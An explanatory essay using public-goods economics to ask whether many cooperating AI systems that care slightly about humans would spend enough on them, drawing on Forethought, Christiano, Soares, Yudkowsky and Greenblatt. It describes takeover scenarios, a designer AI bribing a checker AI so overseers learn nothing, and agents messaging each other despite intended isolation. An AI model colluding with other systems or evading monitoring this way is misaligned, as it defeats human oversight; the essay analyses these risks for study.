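# Perfect cooperation among AI systems and what humans need

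## Why might cooperation among AI systems seem to protect humans?

Some researchers who study the long-term effects of AI expect a future with many AI systems, built by different developers and pursuing different goals, that each outperform people at nearly everything. They call such a future multipolar, in contrast to a unipolar one, in which a single system or government holds decisive power. In a multipolar future, AI systems might control most of the world's resources, and how well people lived would then depend largely on how the systems used those resources.

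One argument for optimism, from the economics of public goods, assumes that each AI system has at least a slight concern for human welfare. That concern may produce no help if every system wants people to do well but would rather leave the helping to another system. According to the argument, AI systems that are good enough at making agreements will overcome this problem, pool their contributions and look after people. Much of this is right, but the conclusion does not follow, because an agreement among AI systems delivers the human welfare that those systems want, which may not be what people need or would choose.

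### Public goods and free-riding

A public good benefits everyone who values it, no matter who pays, and one party's benefit does not use it up. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. No country can keep another from enjoying a stable climate, and one country's enjoyment leaves just as much for the rest. A loaf of bread has neither property, because the baker can refuse to hand it over and eating it uses it up.

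Four households live on an unlit private lane. A street lamp costs $300 a year, and each household would pay at most $120 a year to have one, an amount economists call its valuation of the lamp. No household will buy the lamp alone, because it would pay $300 for something worth $120 to it. But the four valuations total $480, so if the households split the cost equally, each would pay $75 and gain $45 a year.

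The lane may still stay dark. Suppose the fourth household expects the other three to put in $100 each. Those three would still gain by doing so, and the fourth would get its light for free. Free-riding means paying less for a public good than it is worth to you because others may pay, and all four households are tempted to do it. Blomquist and colleagues describe this pattern among countries and companies, which may spend too little on AI safety because they expect to benefit from what others spend.

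A binding contract solves the households' problem. Each household is a bargainer, meaning a party whose consent the agreement needs and whose interests it must therefore serve. Their fallback, which is what they get if they reach no agreement, is the dark lane. No household will agree to pay more than $120, because above that price it would prefer the dark lane. Below that limit they can haggle, and a stubborn household may pay only $20 while the others make up the difference.

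However they split the bill, the lit lane is efficient, which means that no party in the count could gain without another party in the count losing. Efficiency also settles how many lamps to put up. If a second lamp, again at $300, were worth only $40 to each household, the four would be paying $300 for $160 worth of light, and they would do better without it. The efficient level of a public good is the amount at which one more unit costs exactly what it is worth to all the parties in the count together. (Lamps come whole, so here the level is simply one.)

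### Human welfare as a public good among AI systems

People can value a good that they will never use. Many want poverty to end in countries they will never visit. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that works on the transition to advanced AI, treats poverty relief as a typical "moral public good", meaning something that many people want to exist for moral reasons. Each of these people would rather pay a share than see no relief, but would prefer that the others pay. Forethought takes the term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano and credits the economist Milton Friedman with first identifying the problem.

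Human welfare would be a public good among AI systems that care about it. "Care" here means only that a system would give up some resources to make people's lives go better, whether or not it has feelings. Suppose one such system uses its resources to provide a region with clean air, food and medicine, and people live well there. Every other system that cares about human welfare also gets an outcome it values, without giving up any resources. The first system has no practical way to keep this benefit to itself, and one system's benefit doesn't reduce another's.

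For the people who live in the region, food and medicine are ordinary private goods, because a dose that one patient takes is no longer available to anyone else. The public good is the well-being of those people, and in this accounting the AI systems are the ones who benefit from it. Whether the people whose well-being makes up this good also count among its buyers is a separate question.

Free-riding could leave people with nothing even if every AI system cares about them. Suppose there are twenty systems, the region takes 10 units of resources, and each system values it at 1 unit. No system will give up 10 units for something it values at 1. But the region is worth 20 units to all of them together, twice what it takes, so if each contributed half a unit, they could have the region and all be better off. If they fail to agree, the people get nothing.

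### The hopeful inference

The argument for optimism generalises from cases like this one. It runs as follows:

1. Each of the powerful AI systems cares at least slightly about human welfare.
2. If the systems act separately, each leaves the cost to the others, and free-riding wastes much of the care that they have between them.
3. Better coordination ends free-riding, because the systems can bind one another to pay.
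4. So humans are safe.

The question is whether the last step follows from the three premises. Any of them could be disputed, and many people would dispute the first, but even a reader who accepts all three cannot yet conclude that humans are safe. The premises support only the weaker claim that humans are better off than they would be with AI systems that free-ride.

The inference is still appealing, and an essay from Forethought comes close to making it, though about people rather than AI systems. The essay imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something that all of them value, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values the simulations a thousand times as much as the shared good, so each person acting alone chooses simulations. But if they all agree to switch, each person gives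 up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of the shared good, each worth a thousandth as much to them. The deal is therefore a thousand times better for each person than acting alone. Forethought concludes that the difference between a very selfish person and a very altruistic one might not matter so much, "as long as everyone cares at least a bit".

If AI systems take the place of the galaxy owners and human welfare takes the place of the shared good, step 4 can look like simple arithmetic. But the arithmetic depends on how the owners value things. In the example, they value a second galaxy of either good exactly as much as the first, and Forethought says it is unsure whether future preferences will be like that. If people instead devote a fixed share of their resources to shared goods whatever the price, as the essay suggests many do today, coordination does not raise their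 spending on those goods.

### Why many expect AI systems to coordinate well

Agreements between people often fail because neither side can see what the other intends and because promises are hard to enforce. AI systems might avoid both problems. An AI system is a program, so another system could in principle inspect its code and work out what it will do before relying on it. A system might also alter itself so that it could no longer break a given commitment, and let its partners verify the change. Two systems could even merge their goals by building a successor that pursues a weighted mixture of them and giving it their resources. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, argues that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent. He imagines overseers who have one AI system check another's designs, hoping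 that the two will expose each other. The designer commits itself to share half the universe with any checker that approves its designs. The checker verifies the commitment and approves them, so the overseers learn nothing from the check.

Evidence on whether current AI systems cooperate is mixed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published in August by the evaluation organisation METR, found that roughly 1,200 AI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files during a test of hacking skill, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. It also found that some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. The software blogger Sean Goedecke argues, based on one agent's recorded reasoning, that current models do not cooperate by default and help another agent only when doing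 so helps with their own task.

There is also a theoretical doubt about public goods in particular. Forethought finds free-riding surprisingly hard to escape, even for parties with superhuman technology. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs will collapse when a single party refuses. If the contract needs only nine signatures in ten, it survives a refusal, but each party may then hope that its own signature won't be needed. A party that expects the contract could also change its own values so that it no longer cares about the good. Nobody would then ask it to contribute, and it would still get what it used to want. However, the essay allows that the unanimous contract might work among perfectly rational agents whose preferences others can read, which is roughly what optimists about AI coordination expect AI systems to be.

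How well real AI systems will cooperate is an open question. For the sake of argument, we can assume that they find every agreement that would leave all of them better off, and that no system breaks one. This is the most favorable case for the idea that cooperation among AI systems protects humans. If humans lack protection even then, the reason cannot be that AI systems failed to cooperate.

### Cooperation that leaves humans out

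Yudkowsky reaches a different conclusion from the same premise. Point 34 of *AGI Ruin* describes a world of humanity and twenty superintelligences with different goals. In its natural equilibrium, meaning an arrangement that no party gains by leaving on its own, "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". His reason is that humans cannot reason reliably about the code of superintelligences, and so cannot take part in schemes that rely on such reasoning. The superintelligences need not bear humans any ill will to leave them out, much as two firms negotiating a merger leave out the people who live next door to the factory.

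The passage is more an assertion than a worked argument, and it omits the case where the twenty AI systems care slightly about people. In that case, the two pictures are compatible. The systems could cooperate with each other, refuse to cooperate with humanity, and still devote some resources to human welfare because they want it themselves. Humans would then benefit from the agreement without having a say in it, much as the factory's neighbours might get a park out of the merger if the directors like parks.

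So the hopeful inference skips three questions: how much human welfare the AI systems would pay for, of what kind, and who decides.

The amount AI systems spend on a shared good depends on the sum of their valuations of it, and ending free-riding doesn't raise those valuations. Forethought's galaxy owners agree to switch to the shared good because there are a million of them. If there were only five hundred owners with the same values, each would give up one galaxy and get five hundred galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much. That is half the value of what they gave up, so they would spend nothing on the shared good, however well they coordinated.

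Forethought warns that it matters a great deal what the shared goals are. It imagines people who agree to leave large stretches of space as nature preserves, which Forethought considers a worthless use of resources. Similarly, AI systems might immediately agree to keep humans alive but care very little whether humans run their own affairs.

Even in the example of the lane, it matters who decides. The four households chose one lamp because that was efficient for them, and they may well choose a dim one that doesn't shine into their bedrooms. A nurse who walks home along the lane at three in the morning would like four bright lamps, but she has no part in the bargaining, so her wishes affect the result only as far as one of the households cares about her.

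## How much would perfectly coordinated AI systems spend on humans?

AI systems that coordinate perfectly increase their spending on humans until one more unit would cost more than it is worth to all of them together. Economists call this the Samuelson condition, after Paul Samuelson, who set it out in *The pure theory of public expenditure* (1954). It gives a definite amount once we know what the systems value, but that amount can be far below what humans need.

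### The Samuelson condition

Suppose three AI systems already spend something on human welfare and are considering spending one more unit of resources on it. System A would give up at most 0.5 units of its own resources for the extra help, system B at most 0.4 and system C at most 0.3. These are their marginal valuations, meaning the value each places on the next unit rather than on the whole amount. They total 1.2 units, more than the one unit needed, so stopping at the current level would be inefficient. The systems could contribute 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 units respectively, and each would give up less than the extra help is worth to it.

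As spending grows, each further unit usually matters less to the systems. Suppose their valuations have fallen to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. These total 0.8, less than the unit's cost of 1, so the systems are spending too much. If they cut spending on humans by one unit and split the savings into 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, each receives more than it loses. All three would welcome some change in spending unless their marginal valuations add up to exactly 1.

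Prajapati (2025), in *Decisions of Public Goods Game Through the lens of Game Theory*, derives the condition for two people by holding one person's welfare fixed and making the other as well off as possible. With AI systems A and B, the reasoning runs as follows. B can contribute exactly its marginal valuation to the next unit without becoming worse off, which leaves A to pay 1 minus B's valuation. A gains from doing so as long as its own valuation is higher than that remainder. The gains run out when

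A's marginal valuation + B's marginal valuation = 1.

For a private good, such as a loaf of bread, the valuations don't add up this way. Only one household can eat the loaf, so the baker should bake another if one household values it at more than it costs. Everyone who values a public good benefits from the same unit, so that unit is worth providing if their combined valuations exceed its cost.

Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, calls this the fundamental rule of benefit-cost analysis, with the proviso that the taxes funding the good do not distort people's other choices. Governments can rarely meet that condition, but AI systems that pay by binding agreement need no taxes, so the rule fits them better than it fits most governments.

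The sum includes only what the parties to the agreement would give for the extra unit. Humans are not bargainers, so the sum leaves out what they would give. A system that disliked human flourishing would add a negative term.

### What the systems would give without an agreement

The standard account of voluntary giving comes from *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986). In its model, each party decides how much to give, taking the others' gifts as fixed. According to Ley's 1996 survey of the same title, economists have applied the model to charity, foreign aid and defence spending within alliances.

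Each party in this model buys another unit only if the unit is worth its cost to that party alone. An AI system that values the next unit at 0.5 will not pay 1 for it, even if nine other systems also value it at 0.5. Giving therefore stops when each giver values the next unit at 1. If ten identical systems are giving, the next unit is then worth 10 to them together, but none of them buys it. *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017), a set of teaching notes, works through the case of two givers, whose marginal valuations add up to 2, while the Samuelson condition requires a total of 1.

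Bergstrom, Blume and Varian show that this process has exactly one resting point under very weak assumptions. Each system can therefore predict what humans would get if bargaining failed, which makes the process usable as a fallback.

### A model with ten AI systems

To compare the two outcomes in numbers, suppose n AI systems hold equal shares of the world's total resources, W. Each system divides its share between its own projects and humans. Write x for what one system spends on its own projects and G for what all the systems together spend on humans. Each system prefers whichever outcome gives it the highest value of

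(1 − α) ln x + α ln G.

ln is the natural logarithm, which rises by the same amount each time a quantity doubles, so going from 10 units to 20 matters as much to a system as going from 1,000 to 2,000. α is the system's weight on human welfare. If no other system gave anything, a system would spend a share α of its resources on humans.

An extra unit for humans adds α/G to a system's score, and an extra unit for its own projects adds (1 − α)/x. The ratio of the two is the system's marginal valuation, the most it would give up for one more unit spent on humans:

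marginal valuation = αx / ((1 − α)G).

A system that spends more on itself will give up more to provide humans with another unit, and every system will give up less once humans already receive a lot.

**Without coordination,** each system gives until its own marginal valuation equals 1, so that x = (1 − α)G/α. The n systems together then spend n(1 − α)G/α on themselves. This and G must add up to W, which gives

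G = αW / (n(1 − α) + α).

**With perfect coordination,** the marginal valuations of all n systems add up to 1. The systems' spending on themselves totals W − G, so the condition is α(W − G) = (1 − α)G, which simplifies to

G = αW.

Now suppose there are ten systems, each with a weight of 0.001 on human welfare, and W is 1,000,000 units, so each system holds 100,000. Without coordination, each system contributes about 10 units, and humans get about 100, or 0.0001 of all resources. Coordination ends free-riding, so each system contributes 100 units and humans get 1,000, or 0.001 of the total, which is almost exactly ten times as much.

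Suppose, however, that humans need 0.01W, or 10,000 units. The uncoordinated systems cover a hundredth of this need and the coordinated ones cover a tenth. The table shows what one more unit for humans is worth to the ten systems at several levels of spending, if they share the cost equally.

| Total spending on humans | Value of one more unit to each system | Value to all ten together |
|---|---|---|
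| 100 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| 500 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Between 100 and 1,000 units, free-riding keeps humans from getting more. Beyond 1,000 units, each additional unit costs the systems more than it is worth to them. If spending reached the level of human need, an additional unit would be worth a tenth of its cost to them.

Prajapati's example of roommates who would rather read than clean is the same model with a weight of one third on the shared good. Each roommate has ten hours a week. Two roommates who decide separately clean for 2 hours each, and two who coordinate clean for about 3.3 hours each. With n roommates, the voluntary amount is 10/(2n + 1) hours each, which shrinks towards nothing as the household grows, while the efficient amount stays at 10/3 hours each. (The paper's own three-person example gives 2.5 hours as the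 efficient amount, but this is a slip in the algebra, and 10/3 is correct there too.)

### Why coordination doesn't make the systems more generous

It may seem odd that the coordinated systems stop at 100 units each. Under their agreement, for each unit one system contributes, the other nine together contribute nine more, so each system gives up only a tenth of what it would alone to provide the same help to humans.

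However, with the preferences in this model, a system that gets a discount spends the same amount and buys more help. A system with a weight of 0.001 wants to put a thousandth of its resources into human welfare whether a unit of help costs it 1 or 0.1. At the lower price, the 100 units it spends buy 1,000 units of help, and since all ten systems face the same price, they all want the same total. The Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed pricing public goods this way in 1919, with each person paying a share of the cost that reflects their benefit. Prajapati shows that this pricing brings the roommates to the efficient amount of cleaning.

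The efficient level is therefore what humans would receive if every system ignored the others and spent its α. If the systems already behaved that way, perhaps because they valued the act of giving as well as the result, there would be no free-riding, so an agreement would add nothing. Forethought had this case in mind when it noted that coordination doesn't raise the spending of people who give a fixed share whatever the price.

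The systems spend 1,000 units when each one's valuation is known and counts in full, so the result also doesn't depend on bad bargaining or missing information. In practice, a party to such a deal has a reason to understate how much it cares, because doing so may reduce its contribution, but perfect coordination rules this out by assumption.

### Three ranges of human need

Whether the hopeful inference holds depends on how human need compares with the two levels of spending. For ten systems with a weight of 0.001, there are three ranges:

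| Human need, as a share of all resources | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Up to about 0.0001 | Met anyway |
| From about 0.0001 to 0.001 | Met only with coordination |
| Above 0.001 | Not met even with perfect coordination |

In the middle range, the optimists are right. If humans needed 0.0005 of all resources, free-riding would leave them with a fifth of what they needed, and an agreement among the AI systems would give them twice what they needed. The example assumes that humans need 0.01 of all resources, which puts them in the bottom row, but they may actually need much less.

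With a hundred systems instead of ten, the lower boundary falls to about 0.00001 and the upper one stays at 0.001. Adding systems therefore widens the range in which coordination makes a difference, but doesn't change the most it can achieve for humans.

In the bottom row, all ten systems would refuse a proposal to cover the full 10,000 units by contributing 1,000 each, which is more generous than the efficient level. Without an agreement, humans would get about 100 units and each system would keep nearly everything it has. Compared with that outcome, each system would judge the proposal, by its own values, to be as bad as losing about 530 units from its own projects.

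If the only alternative were no agreement, the ten systems would accept a smaller proposal, up to about 3,700 units in total with equal shares. That would cover little more than a third of the need. All ten would then gain by cutting the total to 1,000 units, and systems that find every agreement that benefits all of them would agree to that cut too, so better coordination would reduce the help humans receive in this case.

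### Unequal systems

Real AI systems would differ in resources and in how much they care about humans. Differences in resources matter a good deal when there is no agreement, but according to Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, a small transfer of wealth between two contributors leaves the total unchanged. In the ten-system example, each system gives about 10 units. If one system loses 5 units to another, it gives 5 less and the other gives 5 more, so humans receive the same amount.

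A large transfer has a different effect because it changes who gives. Suppose one system holds half of all resources and the other nine split the rest. The large system spends 500 units on humans, a thousandth of what it has, and the small ones see no reason to add anything. Humans get five times as much as when all ten had equal resources. Ley describes a related result for two people with identical preferences. Once one is too poor to contribute to a public good, a further small transfer from the poorer to the richer raises their combined welfare, partly because the richer one then provides more of the good.

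If perfectly coordinated systems all have the same α, they spend the efficient level, αW, on humans, however the total resources W are divided among them. A single system that owned everything would spend the same amount. Ten perfectly coordinated systems would therefore treat humans as one all-powerful system with the same values would. If people would be unsafe under that single system, dividing its power among ten perfect cooperators would not make them safer.

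Differences in how much the systems care do affect the total. We can describe an efficient agreement as one that maximises a weighted sum of the systems' scores, where a system's weight, λ, is its bargaining power and all the weights add up to 1. Solving for the best division, system i spends λᵢ(1 − αᵢ)W on its own projects. What remains goes to humans:

G/W = λ₁α₁ + λ₂α₂ + … + λₙαₙ.

Humans' share of resources is the average of the weights the systems place on human welfare, with each system counted in proportion to its bargaining power. An average can't exceed its largest value, so if no system would devote more than a thousandth of its resources to humans when acting alone, they won't devote more than a thousandth of the total under any efficient agreement.

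Bargaining power depends on resources but also on what a system gets if talks fail, which puts the systems that care most at a disadvantage. Suppose nine of the ten equal systems have an α of 0.001 and the tenth has 0.02. If they had equal bargaining power, the average would be 0.0029, so humans would get 2,900 units, including 100 from each of the nine. But without an agreement, the tenth system would spend 2,000 units on humans by itself, and the nine would benefit without contributing. Because they would lose little if talks failed, the nine won't contribute more than about 37 units each, and the tenth contributes the rest. The total is still just under 2,900, so the bargaining mostly affects how much each system contributes.

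Two consequences follow for the argument that humans are safe among many cooperating AI systems.

Dividing the same resources among more systems does not raise the efficient share, because the number of systems, n, cancels out of the formula. If a thousand slightly caring systems held the resources instead of ten, each would have a hundredth as much and, in this model, would give humans a hundredth as much, so the total would be the same.

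If only one system cares about humans, coordination adds nothing. Suppose the tenth system keeps its α of 0.02 and the other nine have an α of zero. The tenth spends 2,000 units on humans with or without an agreement, because the other nine would contribute nothing to a good they don't value. (Deals on other matters could make it richer, in which case it would spend a fiftieth of the gain on humans.) *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, a chapter of an economics book, makes the same point about bread. Nobody else values your loaf, so you have no reason to bargain over it, and you buy bread until the next loaf is worth what it costs you.

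### When the efficient amount is zero

The model's use of a logarithm favors humans because, as spending on them approaches zero, the next unit becomes enormously valuable to any system with an α above zero. Such a system therefore always spends something on humans. But a system could care about humans without having logarithmic preferences.

Suppose instead that each unit spent on humans is worth v units to each system, however much humans have already received. A system's score is then x + vG. A system acting alone will spend on humans only if v is at least 1, and a group of systems will do so only if their v's add up to at least 1.

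Twenty systems with a v of 0.01 each have valuations that add up to 0.2. If every system gave one unit, humans would receive 20 units, and each system would get a benefit worth 0.2 units, leaving it worse off by 0.8. The loss grows in proportion to the gift, so the efficient amount is zero. These systems care about humans, in the sense that each would give up a hundredth of a unit for humans to receive one. But no contract would make helping worthwhile for them, because each unit given to humans is worth only 0.2 units to all twenty combined.

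So "cares slightly about humans" can describe two different dispositions. A system with an α of 0.001 will set aside a thousandth of its resources for humans, however rich it becomes. A system with a v of 0.01 has a fixed limit on what it will give up for humans, and if helping them takes more than that, it gives nothing, even if it owns a galaxy. Anyone who argues from slight concern has to show either that AI systems would have the first disposition or that their limits would be high enough.

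In the linear case, the number of systems does matter. A hundred systems with a v of 0.01 would just reach the threshold of 1. With one more system, spending everything on humans would be efficient, because each unit moved from the systems' own projects would be worth 1.01 units to the group. Forethought's galaxy owners have preferences like these, so whether they switch to the shared good depends on how many of them there are.

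The two models differ on how the number of AI systems affects spending because they make different assumptions about small systems. In the logarithmic model, a system with a tenth of the resources will give up a tenth as much for the next unit of human welfare, so splitting a large system into ten small ones doesn't change the sum of their valuations. In the linear model, a small system will give up as much as a large one, so the same split multiplies the sum by ten. Anyone who expects safety from the number of AI systems alone is relying on something close to the linear assumption, which also implies that twenty systems with a v of 0.01 would spend nothing.

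### A habitat that the systems decline to build

Some forms of help are useful only when complete. Suppose that humans can live well only in a habitat that takes 100 units of resources to build, and that a half-built habitat is useless. Twenty AI systems would all like to see it built, and each values it at 3 units.

Their valuations total 60. According to Prajapati, a public project of this kind should go ahead only if the valuations add up to at least the cost. Here they are 40 units short, so the efficient decision is not to build.

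No way of dividing the cost changes this. If the twenty systems split the cost equally, each pays 5 units for a habitat worth 3 to it. If some pay less, others must pay more than 5. At least one system will therefore always be asked to pay more than the habitat is worth to it. The agreement needs that system's consent, so there is no contract that all twenty would sign.

This case differs only in its numbers from the earlier one, where the region took 10 units to look after and an agreement would have saved the people. The systems here care three times as much, but the habitat takes ten times as many units to look after.

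The AI systems may have cooperated perfectly and still left the habitat unbuilt, because it would have cost more than it was worth to all of them together. An outsider might suspect that they had failed to cooperate, since all of them wanted the habitat and none of them paid for it. The humans who would have lived there might value it at far more than 100 units, but the systems counted only what it was worth to themselves.

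The systems might still build something smaller. If a habitat for half as many people cost 50 units and each system valued it at 2.6, their valuations would total 52 and they would build it. Half of the people would have a place to live, and the agreement would be efficient for its participants.

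## Would the AI systems' valuations add up to enough?

The habitat required 100 units, and the ten-system example put human need at a hundredth of all resources. In both examples, looking after people takes a lot of resources. Optimists think it would take very little. If AI systems eventually control the resources of many galaxies, keeping everyone alive might take a billionth of the total or less, and systems that care only slightly about people might easily provide that between them.

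### What it would cost to keep people alive

Christiano makes this case in a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Soares argues that an AI system with no concern for people would kill them because it could use Earth's energy and materials for something else. Christiano replies that we should ask how much the system would gain. He guesses the gain would be between a trillionth and a billionth of the system's resources.

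Most of that comes from delay. If AI systems built up industry as fast as possible, they would wreck the climate and kill people as a by-product, so systems that want people to live have to hold back for a while. Christiano guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. Delay matters because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach, but very little is lost in a month.

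Ryan Greenblatt (2025) gives similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. Preserving Earth (avoiding catastrophic environmental damage) would probably take less than a billionth of the resources AI systems will eventually reach. Keeping people alive in shelters on a ruined planet would take less than that. Keeping people only as uploads, meaning digital copies of their minds that run on computers, would take the least, around a trillionth by his estimate.

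Soares also expects the worst because people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and the first may not want a rival. Christiano thinks guarding against this would also take few resources. He says even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious trouble from humans well below one in a billion. Another commenter adds that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little compared with what it takes to keep the person alive.

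These are guesses about the economy of a civilisation that doesn't exist, but they leave a lot of room for error. If Greenblatt's upper figure for Earth were ten thousand times too low, the true figure would still be only a hundred-thousandth of all resources. The estimates also cover only the resources needed for survival, and people might need more to flourish.

### How much would a slightly kind system spend?

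Christiano measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend helping weaker agents get what they want. This is close to the weight on human welfare, α, in the model above. He believes that humanity as a whole would spend well over a millionth of its resources on protecting the preferences of any weak creatures that exist. A trillionth of humanity's resources is only about $100 a year, and people would pay far more than that for many aims, including respect for gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

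Humans are the only example we have of a highly intelligent mind, so Christiano finds it odd to be confident that AI systems will be a million times less kind. He also thinks a little kindness could arise in many ways. AI systems learn by imitating people, many of whom are kind, and treating people well usually benefits them during training. A mind with a jumble of different preferences also has many chances for one of them to favour people. He accepts that kindness might not survive long training on tasks where it is a serious handicap. He thinks someone could reasonably put the chance that AI systems care slightly about people as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

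Soares doubts that humans are kind in the sense that matters. He might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but he wouldn't if the same $5 could turn the fish into creatures that understand friendship. So a cause can be very cheap and still get nothing if the spender prefers a similar one. He also thinks that making an AI system care even slightly about people, and keep caring once it is extremely capable and has reflected on its values, is almost as hard as making it want everything we'd like it to.

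The two of them disagree much less about how many resources people would need. Soares grants that if an AI system spent a trillionth of its resources on people in precisely the right way, they would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he disputes whether the system would care at all, and whether it would care about the right thing.

An AI system might also keep people alive in exchange for something from another party. Greenblatt mentions trade with aliens that the system may meet one day, and "acausal trade", in which parties that can never communicate each do something for the other because they predict that the other will do the same. In the model, either kind of trade would have the same effect as a higher α. Soares thinks sales to aliens are plausible but regards most such hopes as far-fetched.

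### Greenblatt's probabilities

Greenblatt bases a rough forecast on these considerations, which he calls low-effort and very speculative. He assumes that misaligned AI systems, ones that act egregiously against their developers' intentions, have seized effectively all power.

He thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that such systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. The chance that small motives exist and are enough is therefore about 70% (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68).

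He then adjusts his estimate in people's favour. There is perhaps a 30% chance that the systems would put more than a thousandth of their effort into keeping humans alive, enough to overcome most obstacles, and they might not want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

People could also die for reasons that have little to do with the resources needed to keep them alive. Greenblatt gives a 4% chance that AI systems cause extinction because they actively want to kill people or do something equivalent. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, he gives a 5% chance that the takeover itself does, for example because killing people makes the takeover more likely to succeed. Altogether, he puts the chance of extinction given a takeover at about 25%. If humanity survives,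 he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected death toll is around half of everyone alive.

The 70% matters more than the 25% for whether the systems' valuations would add up to enough. One of his reasons a small motive might fail is that competing AI systems could be unable to coordinate during an industrial race. We are assuming perfect coordination, so that reason doesn't apply, and the figure should be somewhat higher than 70%, though not above 85%.

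The 85% is also the figure people disagree about most. One reader replied that he shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions but could not put the chance of even a little care above 10–15%. He gave about 1% to care that comes from training, 1% to trade with humans in other branches of the universe and 5–10% to trade with aliens. If we replace 85% with 15% in the same calculation, the chance that small motives exist and suffice falls from 68% to 12%.

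### Putting the costs into the model

Suppose there are twenty AI systems with equal resources, and each has a weight on human welfare of 10⁻¹¹, or one part in a hundred billion. The formulas from the ten-system example give their total spending on humans as a share of all resources:

- without coordination, α/n = 10⁻¹¹/20 = 5 × 10⁻¹³ (to a very close approximation);
- with perfect coordination, α = 10⁻¹¹.

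| What the systems might pay for | Cost, as a share of all resources | Covered without coordination | Covered with coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads | 10⁻¹² | Half | Ten times over |
| Earth, at the upper estimate | 10⁻⁹ | 1/2,000 | 1/100 |

In this case, an agreement among the AI systems would save the uploads but not Earth. If preserving Earth takes only a hundredth of the resources in the upper estimate, the agreement would barely be enough to save it too.

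The value 10⁻¹¹ is only an illustration, one at which coordination matters for uploads. Nobody has measured α for systems like these. With twenty systems, coordination determines whether people get something only if α is between the cost of that thing and twenty times that cost. This range is 10⁻¹² to 2 × 10⁻¹¹ for uploads and, at the upper estimate, 10⁻⁹ to 2 × 10⁻⁸ for Earth.

That window is narrow compared with our uncertainty about α. If we thought α was equally likely to fall in each factor-of-ten range between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻³, the chance of it landing in a particular twentyfold range would be about 11%.

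If AI systems were as kind as Christiano thinks humans are, with an α of a millionth, twenty of them would, without any agreement, devote 5 × 10⁻⁸ of all resources to people. That is fifty times the upper estimate for preserving Earth. So if the optimists are right about how kind AI systems would be, people would survive even if the systems never cooperated.

The model assumes that each system gives a fixed share of its resources. The reader who doubted Greenblatt's 85% described the other kind of care, which has a fixed limit. His imaginary AI system loses 1 point for every living person it kills. It gains 10 points when humans use a star and 1,000 points when it uses the star itself. To spare eight billion people, this system would give up as many as eight million stars. But it would never give humans a star to use, because it gains a hundred times as many points from using the star itself.

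Twenty such systems would not agree to give people a star either, because together they would value the gift at only a fifth of what they would give up. Under these systems, people would have what they need to survive and nothing more.

### A hole in the shell around the Sun

In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that we can't rely on a superintelligence to spare Earth just because it would lose little by doing so. He imagines one that encloses the Sun in a shell to capture its energy. Earth catches about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so leaving a hole for Earth would mean giving up that fraction of the energy. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's wealth, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is $77.18. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault won't send you that amount just because he can easily afford it.

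The Arnault comparison correctly answers people who expect to be safe simply because the Solar System is large. A system with an α of zero gives humans nothing, however little they need. But Yudkowsky makes clear that he is answering only that claim, and says that Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie "if he wanted to". Christiano's argument starts from an AI system that wants to spend something on humans, at least slightly, so the comparison doesn't refute it. Yudkowsky has other reasons to doubt that AI systems would care about people.

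If they do care slightly, the size of their resources can matter. With an α of 10⁻¹¹ and only the Sun to live on, the twenty coordinated systems would give up about a forty-fifth of what the hole requires. If they owned a thousand stars like the Sun, the hole would require only 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ of their total resources, and they would give up enough for it even without coordinating. This holds only for systems that give a fixed share of what they own.

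AI systems would probably enclose the Sun long before they reached a thousand other stars, though. They would therefore have to weigh what they would lose by leaving the hole against resources they did not yet have, which a patient system could do.

### Impatience

The estimates of a billionth or less cover only the resources that a delay would put out of reach. For an impatient system, the wait itself would also make its plans less valuable. If it discounts the future at 5% a year, so that 105 units next year are worth the same to it as 100 units today, putting off all its plans by one month would reduce their value by about 0.4%. That loss is four million times the upper estimate for preserving Earth. Even with perfect coordination, systems like this would need an α of about 0.004 to accept the delay.

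Greenblatt lists impatience as one reason a small motive might not be enough. He replies that impatient AI systems are also less likely to take over. They would have less to gain from power that arrives late, and they would be more willing to accept a deal that humans offered them now. This makes it less likely that impatient systems will end up in power, but it doesn't help people if they already are.

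### Priorities too small to act on

People and organisations almost never do things that they want only slightly and that are unrelated to the rest of their work. A company with a hundred thousand employees may never clean the pond behind its car park, even if many of them would be glad to see it done. Finding out what needs doing and assigning someone to do it can take more effort than the result is worth to anyone. AI systems might neglect people in the same way. Greenblatt considers it plausible but unlikely that they would be slightly motivated to keep people alive, know this about themselves, and never act on it.

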